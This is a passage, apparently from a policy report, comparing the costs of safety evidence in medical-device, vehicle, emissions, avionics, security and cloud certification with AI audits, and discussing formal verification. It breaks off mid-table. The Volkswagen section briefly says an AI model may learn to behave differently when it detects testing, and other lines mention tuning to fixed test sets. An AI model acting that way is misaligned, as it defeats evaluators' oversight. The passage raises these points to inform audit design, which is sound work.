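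The fall in hospitalisations is more surprising. Rogers attributes it mainly to lawsuits. In the 1990s, complying with Class II requirements gave many makers a defence in court, but they lost it when their devices moved to Class I. Companies with large assets then had more to lose from an unsafe product. Safety improved most among those companies, and a 2015 deregulation of devices whose makers already lacked this defence had no such effect.

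In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution questioned the safety data in an earlier version of Rogers's paper. The FDA's database of adverse events added reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers in 1996, around the time of many moves to Class I. Low counts before the move could therefore reflect missing reports. In the current version, Rogers also divides serious events by the number of procedures for 15 device types and finds a similar decline. This accounts for changes in how often doctors used the devices, but accounts less well for changes in who had to report problems.

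The estimate of a 32 per cent price decline is also weak because it relies on a language model to match devices to medical procedures. When human coders do the matching, the estimated decline is about 13 per cent.

The age of a type of device seems to affect whether lighter rules are safe. Rogers estimates that a move from Class III to Class II stops increasing the share of serious events once the type is about 30 years old. For a move from Class II to Class I, the figure is 63 years. By then, companies and regulators know most of the ways the device fails, so further testing before sale adds less information.

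For newer, high-risk devices, trials can be worth their cost. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020), by Matthew Grennan and Robert Town, compares Europe and the United States in their regulation of coronary stents, small tubes that keep arteries open. Doctors cannot easily judge a new stent without trial results. Grennan and Town used a model to weigh this information against the cost and delay of trials. They estimated that US requirements were close to the level with the greatest total benefit, while Europe would have gained from more testing.

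### Europe's Medical Device Regulation

Europe later required stronger clinical evidence under its Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021 and makes companies recertify devices that were already on sale. These requirements increased demand for assessments just as the supply of assessors tightened, because the notified bodies that issue certificates also had to qualify again. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new rules and issued 1,990 certificates.

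A 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, found that certification typically took 13 to 18 months and that many companies planned to withdraw products. The association wanted lighter rules, and planned withdrawals don't prove a shortage. But the EU was worried enough to extend the deadlines in March 2023, to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed further changes, including an end to the fixed five-year life of certificates.

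Recertification costs about the same no matter how many patients use a device, so products for rare conditions are the most likely to be withdrawn. Manufacturers may drop some of them because they sell too little to justify a new file, even if doctors have used them safely for decades. Suddenly raising evidence requirements can therefore remove good products from the market along with bad ones, particularly if the regulator has not first made sure there are enough assessors.

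### Agreeing changes in advance

Software makers face an extra cost because they often change their products after approval. A significant change to a 510(k) device normally needs a new submission, and one to a PMA device needs a supplement. A supplement with a 180-day review costs $95,510. These changes are reviewed for a reason, as PMA supplements are associated with a roughly 30 per cent higher risk of recall, according to *Higher recall risk for PMA-approved devices with supplements, study suggests* (Schmitt, 2023).

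Since December 2022, the law has allowed a maker to ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If a later update follows the plan, the maker can release it without a new submission but still has to run the tests and keep the results.

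The maker of a program that looks for lung tumours on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new brands of scanner and promise to release an update only if the new version finds at least 90 per cent of the tumours in a fixed set of test images. With four such updates a year, the maker would save about $115,000 in 510(k) fees and, more importantly, avoid four waits for clearance. Using the program to look for heart disease would fall outside the plan, because it would change the device's intended use.

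The plan mainly reduces delay, while most of the testing cost remains. It may steer makers toward improvements they can describe in advance, since unexpected improvements still need a full review. A fixed test set also becomes less informative if makers tune each update to pass it, so the protocol needs fresh test data.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

Some of these lessons apply directly to AI. As with devices, the official fee or auditor's bill may matter much less than the cost of tests, staff and delay. Clear guidance should help frontier developers as it helped makers of new heart devices. Europe's shortage of device assessors is a warning for states that plan to require AI audits before enough auditors exist.

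The methods used to evaluate medical devices suit downstream AI products with a narrow purpose. A tool that ranks job applicants, for example, has an intended use, a known group of people it affects and errors that a tester can count. Its maker could agree in advance to retrain it on new job descriptions as long as error rates for different groups of applicants stayed within set limits.

A general-purpose model has no comparable intended use. A pivotal device trial costs about $31 million and tests one treatment in one group of patients. At that price, testing a model for 100 uses would cost about $3.1 billion, and users would soon find other uses. Frontier developers therefore test for a few dangerous abilities, which is cheaper, but a good result provides little evidence about harms nobody thought to test for. Device trials also rarely have to account for people trying to make the product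 dangerous.

Equivalence would appeal to AI developers as a shortcut, because they could argue that each model is about as safe as the last. The history of surgical meshes suggests how this could go wrong. If each release were allowed to be 5 per cent riskier than its predecessor, the original model's tenth successor would be 63 per cent riskier than the original. Comparing every model with a fixed limit avoids this drift, but it costs more if testers have to repeat every test. Similarity is also harder to establish for AI models than for meshes, because new abilities can appear without any visible change in a model's design.

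Change plans could work for limited updates, such as a new version of a filter that must block a fixed share of attacks. They are much less suitable for training a more capable model, because the developer cannot list in advance everything the model will learn to do. Frontier safety policies already use part of this idea by setting thresholds before training, but a threshold covers only the risks its authors anticipated.

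Relying on evidence gathered after release is also harder for AI. Major models come out within months of each other, so a developer may have replaced a model several times before a slow-developing harm becomes visible. The developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Rogers's results on lawsuits apply to AI only where courts can trace the harm and the company can pay for it. That may be true of a biased hiring tool, but it is much less likely for a catastrophe whose damage exceeds everything the developer owns. Rogers also finds that lighter rules stop adding risk once a type of device has been in use for 30 years, and no type of frontier model is anywhere near that age.

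## What car safety certification shows about the cost of evidence

Makers of higher-risk medical devices need the FDA's permission before selling them, but a carmaker in the United States can sell a new model without any safety approval because the law lets it certify for itself that the car meets safety standards. In Europe, an authority has to approve the model first. The American and European systems for cars make companies pay for evidence at different times, but neither was designed for driverless cars, whose worst failures are too rare to show up in tests before launch.

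### Self-certification and type approval

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets minimum standards for features such as brakes and airbags. The manufacturer certifies that its cars meet them and must take "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA (2020) confirmed that the official test procedures govern the agency's own tests, so a manufacturer can base its certificate on other evidence. NHTSA does not approve cars, but it has run its own compliance tests since 1968. If a car has a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify owners and fix it, usually free of charge (NHTSA, 2016).

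The European Union uses type approval, in which authorities verify that a vehicle meets the standards before the manufacturer may market it, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*. The manufacturer therefore pays for all the required evidence, and for any wait, before the first sale. A US manufacturer certifies its own vehicles, so it decides how much to spend before launch and risks paying for a recall later. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* argues that self-certification costs less and brings safety improvements to market sooner.

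Self-certification does not necessarily lead to less testing. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, argues that its members test with a wide margin for error because NHTSA can pick any new car at random for testing. The strength of this incentive depends on the odds of getting caught. Suppose thorough testing costs $2 million and recalling 200,000 cars at $100 each would cost $20 million. Skipping the tests then saves money if the chance of a recall that they would have prevented is below 10 per cent.

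California's SB 53 resembles self-certification but lacks the fixed performance standards and regular government tests that give a US carmaker's declaration its weight.

### How ISO 26262 matches evidence to risk

ISO 26262 is an international standard for electrical and electronic systems that affect a car's safety, such as automatic braking. Engineers list what could go wrong and rate each hazardous event on three scales:

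- severity, from S1 for light injuries to S3 for injuries likely to kill;
- exposure, from E1 for situations that hardly ever arise to E4 for everyday ones;
- controllability, from C1 if nearly every driver could avoid harm to C3 if few could.

The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. The table in LDRA's *ISO 26262*, a guide from a company that sells testing tools, is equivalent to adding the three ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. If the steering locks at motorway speed, people could die (S3), the situation is common (E4) and few drivers could cope (C3), so the total is 10. A fault that is equally deadly and hard to control but could occur only in very rare situations (E1) scores 7, which gives ASIL A.

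Higher levels require stronger evidence. For software at the lowest level, the main recommendation is to run every statement in the program at least once. At ASIL D, the highest level, tests should also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Two tests can produce both outcomes of a decision with five conditions, but showing the effect of each condition takes at least six. ASIL D also calls for an assessor from outside the department that built the system. The extra tests and the outside assessor are mainly evidence costs, whereas a backup sensor that the analysis shows to be necessary is an implementation cost.

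Solcept, an engineering consultancy, publishes estimates of the effort at different levels. The last column below gives them in dollars, at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for software work.

| Total score | Level | Hours per 1,000 lines of code | Cost of 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 | ASIL A or B | 125 to 500 | $190,000 to $750,000 |
| 9 or 10 | ASIL C or D | 400 to 2,500 | $600,000 to $3.75 million |

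The midpoint of the upper range is about four times that of the lower one, but the evidence behind these figures is weak. Solcept sells safety engineering, and it puts a question mark beside ASIL C in its own table. Solcept notes that one of its sources, an aviation radio study, relied on "industry averages" of unknown origin, and that another left out the cost of tools. The hours also cover both building and documenting the software, so they overstate the cost of the evidence. Engineers have no agreed rule for how costs rise from one level to the next.

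Even so, a large difference between levels gives companies a reason to rate hazards leniently. The exposure rating is partly a matter of judgement, and lowering it by one step can move a system from ASIL C to B. AI safety policies that require more evidence above a capability threshold create a similar incentive to rate a model just below it.

The controllability scale also assumes a human driver. Synopsys, which sells software for chip and system design, points out that the standard therefore does not directly cover fully driverless cars.

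### Why test driving could not prove driverless cars safe

The obvious alternative was to drive the cars until their record showed they were safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles that would take. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher.

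The table gives their results for deaths and for reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common. The times are how long 100 cars would take, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
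| The rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| A rate 20 per cent below human drivers' | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

A test driver who earns $30 an hour and averages 25 miles an hour costs $1.20 a mile, so wages alone would have come to $330 million for 275 million miles and about $13 billion for 11 billion miles.

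A safe car could also fail the shortest test, which requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have a 5 per cent chance of none. A fleet twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths and have only a 22 per cent chance of passing. After one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. After a major software update during those years, the earlier miles might also no longer count.

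A safety researcher objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone, and that developers should ask how much driving adds to the confidence they already have. Suppose a car is either ten times as safe as human drivers or three times as dangerous. Engineers who are 90 per cent sure it is the safe kind can be 98 per cent sure after 50 million miles without a death. If they start at 50 per cent, the same miles take them only to 83 per cent. Counting that earlier confidence makes road evidence more useful, but the conclusion then depends heavily on the work done before launch, and the researcher agreed that strong claims remain hard to prove.

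### Simulation, safety cases and evidence from service

Kalra and Paddock recommended combining road tests with simulation, tests of particular scenarios, and pilot studies, under rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. Driverless car companies have since adopted much of this approach.

Simulation lets engineers repeat dangerous situations cheaply. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they cover only crashes that human drivers had and depend on how realistically the simulation models other road users. Checking the simulator against real driving adds to the cost of the evidence.

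A safety case can bring such results together. UL 4600, a standard that Underwriters Laboratories published in April 2020, describes what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover. It does not set a driving test or prescribe any technology. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're not standardizing the product." The third edition added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

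UL 4600 lists hazards and topics for engineers to consider, and engineers are supposed to add any others that apply to their vehicle. The scope statement in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. A company can therefore use expert analysis in place of an impossible number of test miles, but someone still has to judge whether its argument is good enough.

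Service on public roads then provides evidence no company could afford to gather beforehand. Passengers pay for many of the miles, and companies must report crashes to NHTSA anyway, so each extra mile of evidence costs the company little. But the public shares the risk while the evidence accumulates. Waymo uses its road record to check its earlier judgement, and relies on its safety framework and safety case to decide whether a new software release is ready.

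### What Waymo's average leaves out

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's simplest test. The company calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while human drivers would have had 3.77 in the same areas. That is 82 per cent fewer, or about 840 fewer crashes in total. By the same comparison, they had 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

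The injury result looks robust. Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but without this adjustment the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over an earlier 50 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically reliable comparison of deaths alone.

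The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few miles on freeways. Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, and its cars soon had trouble with road works. It paused freeway rides in May 2026. In June it recalled more than 3,800 cars that might enter closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

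The changes did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars were involved in 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety." *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then suspended freeway rides nationwide, affecting five of its 13 operating areas.

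Waymo later issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One was for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault that a software update had already fixed. The other concerned closed lanes, for which Waymo had no fix by 30 November except keeping its cars off freeways.

The company reports that the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so these incidents would not have changed its injury figures even if the comparison had included freeways. If all 11 closed-lane incidents had injured someone and counted towards the total, the reduction would have fallen only from 82 to 81 per cent. A car can therefore have an excellent average safety record while repeatedly failing in a rare situation that could kill road workers.

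Targeted tests are better at finding such failures. If a car handles 300 varied and realistic lane closures without an error, engineers can be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that it fails in fewer than 1 per cent of similar closures. Such tests cost far less than waiting for closures to occur in ordinary driving, but engineers have to think of the situation first. An AI developer faces the same problem when it gives a well-tested chatbot control of a computer, because the chatbot's record contains little evidence about the new setting.

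Software changes also limit what Waymo's average crash rate shows. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that Waymo's cars today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo combines data from all its software versions because splitting the data would make the results less certain. As the fleet drives more, this becomes less of a problem for common failures. The fleet had driven over 220 million miles by the end of March (Quartz, 2026), roughly 50 million more than three months earlier. At its average rate, it would have about 34 injury crashes over those 50 million miles, enough to reveal a large change. Human drivers, at the 2013 national rate, would have only about one death in 100 million miles, so a change in the death rate could go unnoticed for years.

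### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Approval before sale also fails if a product can detect the approval test. US emissions rules, unlike the safety rules, require every car to have a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* from CARB, California's air regulator. Volkswagen admitted installing software in nearly half a million diesel cars to defeat the test, according to Yacobucci (2015) of the Congressional Research Service.

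The official emissions test followed a fixed laboratory procedure, which made results repeatable and easy to compare but also made the test easy to detect. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, Volkswagen's software detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

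Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed it, just as running more trials does not help when an AI model detects that it is being tested. Unlike Volkswagen's software, a model may learn to behave differently during tests without its developer intending it.

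In September 2015, the EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to find such software, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports. The European Union went further and added an on-road test to type approval, which applied to new models from September 2017. During the test, a car must carry portable instruments for about an hour and a half to two hours of town, country and motorway driving. Traffic, weather and hills vary, so software cannot easily match the trip to a known pattern.

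The same variation and the portable instruments make results less precise. The EU therefore let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road at first, and later lowered this to about 1.4 times. A car that emitted 40 times the standard would have failed even the looser limit.

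## What software certification shows about the cost of evidence

Aviation authorities, security agencies and government buyers of cloud services have required outside evidence about software. Most of this evidence is expensive because people have to write it and other people have to read it. Since 2025, AI has made mathematical proof, one of the strongest kinds of evidence, much cheaper. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the software should do, and nobody can write such a statement for most of what a large AI model does.

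### DO-178C and aircraft software

DO-178C is the standard that aviation authorities use to judge the software in civil aircraft. Engineers assign the software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that the tests cover every requirement. Ansys, an engineering software company, explains that some objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

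| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

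DO-178C requires more test coverage at stricter levels, much as the car standard ISO 26262 does, and its level A requires the same check of each condition as ASIL D. Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure which code the tests ran. According to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C*, this reveals code the tests missed, so that engineers can add tests for it.

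Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists the evidence the company has to keep: test procedures and results, the coverage analysis, and reports on reviews of all requirements, design and code. Reviewers usually examine this evidence at several stages of development, so there is no fixed waiting period at the end, but a gap they find late can delay the whole aircraft.

Companies rarely publish what each level costs, but the number of objectives allows a rough estimate. If each objective took 100 hours and any independent check took another 50, the work at $150 an hour would cost about $400,000 at level D, $970,000 at C, $1.2 million at B and $1.3 million at A. The cost would more than double from D to C, then rise by about 21 per cent to B and 10 per cent to A. Real objectives differ greatly in effort, and the extra tests would make the increases to B and A larger.

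This evidence shows that the software meets its requirements, but the requirements can be wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The software worked as specified, but the specification let it act on data from a single sensor.

### Common Criteria and security products

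Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. The vendor writes a security target, which describes what the product is supposed to do, and pays an accredited laboratory to check the product against it. A government body then reviews the laboratory's work. In the United States, this is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). Since 2002, federal policy has required national security systems to use evaluated products.

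The standard has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs). At EAL 1, the laboratory mainly checks that the security functions match their description. By EAL 4, it also examines the detailed design and some of the source code, and EAL 7 requires a formal, mathematical treatment of the design. Like the AI Assurance Levels, EALs measure how thorough the examination was, so a product with a higher EAL isn't necessarily more secure.

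According to *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a UT Austin lecture, an EAL 2 evaluation costs $100,000 to $170,000 and takes four to six months. An EAL 4 evaluation costs $300,000 to $750,000 and takes one to two years. Jackson (2007), in *The Common Criteria*, reports studies that put a typical evaluation at $250,000 and two years.

These prices exclude much of the vendor's own work. Laboratory officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that vendors took about six months on average to write the required documents before testing could begin (*Information Assurance*, 2006). Two employees working full-time for those six months at $150 an hour each would cost about $300,000, more than the laboratory's fee at EAL 2. With the six months included, the whole process takes 10 to 12 months at EAL 2 and 18 to 30 months at EAL 4. Vendors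 that keep their documents up to date pay less for later evaluations.

Vendors had often released a newer version of a product by the time the old one was certified. Of 18 federal agencies that bought evaluated products, 10 told GAO that the approved list did not contain the latest versions. A shortage of reviewers threatened to make this worse. NIAP lost about ten reviewers in fiscal year 2005, and training a replacement took one to two years. By February 2006, 142 products were in evaluation, and five to seven more entered each month.

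Critics also doubted that the evaluations improved security. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said, "You are testing the paperwork." The article counted 186 validated products, of which 181 were at EAL 4 or below, where evaluators looked mostly at documents and the development process. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said that even the higher levels did not require a search of the code for bugs. He also said that vendors who disliked one evaluator's answer went to another.

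Paller exaggerated, because laboratories did test security functions. NIAP officials told GAO that nearly every evaluation found flaws and that evaluations led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed software. But some of the flaws were in the documentation, and one laboratory had found such flaws in all 90 products it had evaluated. A vendor could also remove a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it. The certificate would then be accurate, but a buyer who didn't read the security target could easily think it covered that feature.

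GAO could not settle the argument because NIAP had not collected data on what the evaluations found. The laboratories had the data but could not share it because of confidentiality agreements with vendors. After years of mandatory evaluations, the government could not show how much security it was getting for the money. An AI audit scheme could avoid this if, from the start, it required auditors to report how many faults they find and how many the developer fixes.

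The scheme changed slowly. GAO later recorded that the Defense Department had carried out GAO's recommendation to train vendors. In 2006, NIAP planned to charge for its reviews and concentrate on medium and high assurance levels, but from about 2009 it moved away from general levels altogether and began to require a protection profile for each type of product. Each profile lists the threats, the necessary security functions and the tests that laboratories must run. In 2014, the participating countries agreed to limit recognition of each other's certificates largely to evaluations based on shared profiles or at EAL 2 or below.

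Specific tests make results easier to compare and leave evaluators less room to be lenient. They also reduce how much a vendor has to write about its own design. However, a new kind of product has to wait until someone writes a profile for it.

### FedRAMP and cloud services

FedRAMP, which began in 2011, authorises cloud services for use by US government agencies. On its traditional route, a provider documents how it meets a set of security controls, such as encrypting stored data. The set has 156 controls for low-impact services, 323 for moderate-impact ones and 410 for high-impact ones. An independent assessor tests the controls, and an agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The provider must then send regular vulnerability scans and be reassessed every year.

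This process has often taken a year or more. In 2024 GAO reported that agencies' and providers' estimates of its cost ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. They had not all counted the same things. A provider that has to rebuild its service to meet the controls will report a much higher cost than one that only has to document them. Rebuilding is an implementation cost, so the higher estimates are a poor measure of what the evidence costs.

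In March 2025, FedRAMP announced a new route called 20x, which replaces much of the written description with automated checks. For example, a provider's systems can report directly whether every account uses a second form of identification, so the provider no longer has to write pages about how its staff log in. The first pilot covered low-impact services and led to about a dozen authorisations in 2025, and a pilot for moderate-impact services began that November.

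FedRAMP authorised more than twice as many services in the 2025 financial year as in the year before. Most used the traditional route, so the increase mainly shows that officials handled applications faster and is not yet evidence that automated checks work better.

Automated checks are better than annual assessments at tracking settings that change often. An annual assessment could miss a storage folder that someone makes public in March and closes in May, while a daily check would find it. But the check only covers the systems the provider connects to it. If a script reads a list of 10,000 accounts that leaves out 200 contractors, it can wrongly report full compliance every day. So an assessor must still examine the check itself, though not every result. Frontier developers could use the same method to show who has access to a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training.

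### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification gives stronger evidence than testing. Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the code must do, and prove mathematically that the code meets it for every input the specification covers. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, far more than anyone could test, but a proof can cover them all.

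Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for most software. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel (the core of an operating system). Verifying its 8,700 lines of code took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At 2,000 hours a year and $150 an hour, that is $6 million, or about $690 per line of code. The kernel's developers have published a lower figure of about $400 per line. Even at that rate, verifying a million-line program would cost $400 million if the cost grew only in proportion to the code. CompCert, a verified compiler, needed about eight lines of proof for each line of the compiler. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) says that such costs limit how much software gets verified.

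AI began to reduce the labour of writing proofs before it could do the whole job. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early version of Claude Code that completed many difficult proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. Category (2026) reports that a proof about transaction fees took its staff four person-weeks in July 2025, and estimates that AI agents would now cut the time to less than one. At $150 an hour, the cost would fall from $24,000 to less than $6,000.

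Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project so far. Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, code that many other programs reuse. All of them were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes.

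Each of these tests already contained a small program that uses the library, along with conditions that should never fail. The researchers turned the tests into specifications that no input under 64 MB would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed condition. Running the tests could show only that none of the inputs tried had caused a crash. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of a program called Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks.

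The proofs contain about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a security hole in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Finding and fixing such bugs makes the software safer, so part of the project's cost was an implementation cost.

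If the fifteen people who signed Anthropic's article had all worked full-time for four weeks at $150 an hour, their time would have cost $360,000, or about $2,900 per library. This excludes computing, which may have cost far more, and the tools that researchers had built over the previous decades. The comparison with seL4 is also imperfect, because seL4's proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, while a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

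Other teams have since obtained similar results. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are far more common than the RISC-V type that Anthropic modelled. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had proved central security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. These include forward secrecy, which prevents someone who steals today's keys from reading earlier messages.

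### Why these proofs became cheap

A proof can be very hard to find but easy for a computer to check. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that this makes writing proofs an especially good use of language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. Failed attempts use computing power but take no expert's time, and the checker is small enough for people to examine carefully.

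An outsider therefore doesn't have to trust the AI model that wrote the proof or the company that ran it. The Signal proofs have about 6.5 million lines but rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. An expert who read 100 lines an hour and charged $150 an hour would need 260 hours to read the trusted part, at a cost of $39,000. Reading everything would take 65,000 hours and cost almost $10 million.

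Proofs avoid the main problem with automated compliance with AI law, which is that a convincing report becomes weaker evidence once a careless company can generate one. If a proof checker accepts a proof, the property holds under the stated assumptions, even if a careless company generated the proof.

Those assumptions still matter. Anthropic's proofs do not cover programs that do several things at once, code that a program loads while it runs, or faulty hardware. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a verified program. The runs found no memory errors in the application itself but led to the discovery of two bugs in parts the proofs didn't cover.

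The specification can also be wrong. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that deletes the whole list would meet it, because an empty list is in order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing specifications and choosing assumptions has become the bottleneck now that AI does much of the proving. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but Anthropic's own project supports their point. Claude also wrote a verified interpreter for part of the Python language, and the researchers still compared it with the standard version on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results differed for about 850 programs (0.05 per cent), all of which were known edge cases.

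Anthropic kept this problem small by using specifications that mostly existed already. Almost everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash, and the existing tests showed how to run it. Theorem Labs had used a similar shortcut in *lf-lean*, a project that translates proofs from one language to another. The original text determines what a correct translation must mean, so software can generate the specification.

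### Why neural networks are different

A large language model has no such specification. A proof checker can work with "the program never writes outside its own memory" because this is a precise statement about the program's state. Nobody knows how to define "the model never gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon" that precisely, because it depends on what a text means, what the reader already knows and what the reader does next. A ban on certain words would be easy to define, but it would block harmless biology lessons and miss dangerous instructions that use other words.

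Aviation's tests have a similar limit. The code that runs a neural network largely repeats the same few mathematical operations, and the model's behavior depends mostly on its weights. A handful of prompts could run nearly every statement in that code, so a developer could meet a coverage requirement cheaply and learn almost nothing about how the model behaves.

Engineers can prove that neural networks built for narrow tasks have certain properties. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental networks that advise pilots how to avoid mid-air collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and only five inputs, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. The researchers could therefore state exact rules, such as that the network must not order a turn when the other aircraft is far away. A language model has billions of weights and accepts almost any text, and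 a short list of measurements can't describe the situations it will face.

Cheap proofs are more useful to frontier developers for the ordinary software around a model than for the model itself. A developer could try to prove that every answer passes through the biological weapons filter before it reaches a user, or that an agent's test environment has no route to the internet. Engineers can specify these properties exactly because they concern permissions and data flow. The developer would still have to pay for people or models to attack the filter to find out how often it recognises a dangerous answer.

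## How evidence costs change which practices a developer chooses

Whether a developer pays for such attacks depends partly on what it gets in return. A simple payoff calculation shows how the price of evidence can affect which safety practices a developer adopts, even if the cost of the practices themselves doesn't change.

Suppose a practice prevents harm worth *r* and costs *c* to implement. Proving to outsiders that it works costs *d*. With that proof, the developer earns credit worth *R*, such as a sale, a regulator's approval or a better reputation. Without it, the developer earns no credit. It bears a share *w* of any harm, through lawsuits or lost customers, and other people bear the rest. Its payoff from the practice is

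with evidence: *wr* + *R* − *c* − *d*

without evidence: *wr* − *c*

Nobody has measured *w* for AI developers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes that a language model provider pays nothing directly when a downstream product causes an accident. The provider still has some reason to invest in safety, because downstream developers will pay more for a safer model. But it receives only part of the benefit of its investment through these fees, so it may invest too little. The analysis covers everyday failures such as bad legal advice and excludes catastrophic risks.

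In the example below, *w* is 0.25. Practice A is a written procedure for escalating suspicious accounts, and practice B is a better filter against questions about biological weapons. All amounts are invented and in millions of dollars.

| | Practice A | Practice B |
|---|---|---|
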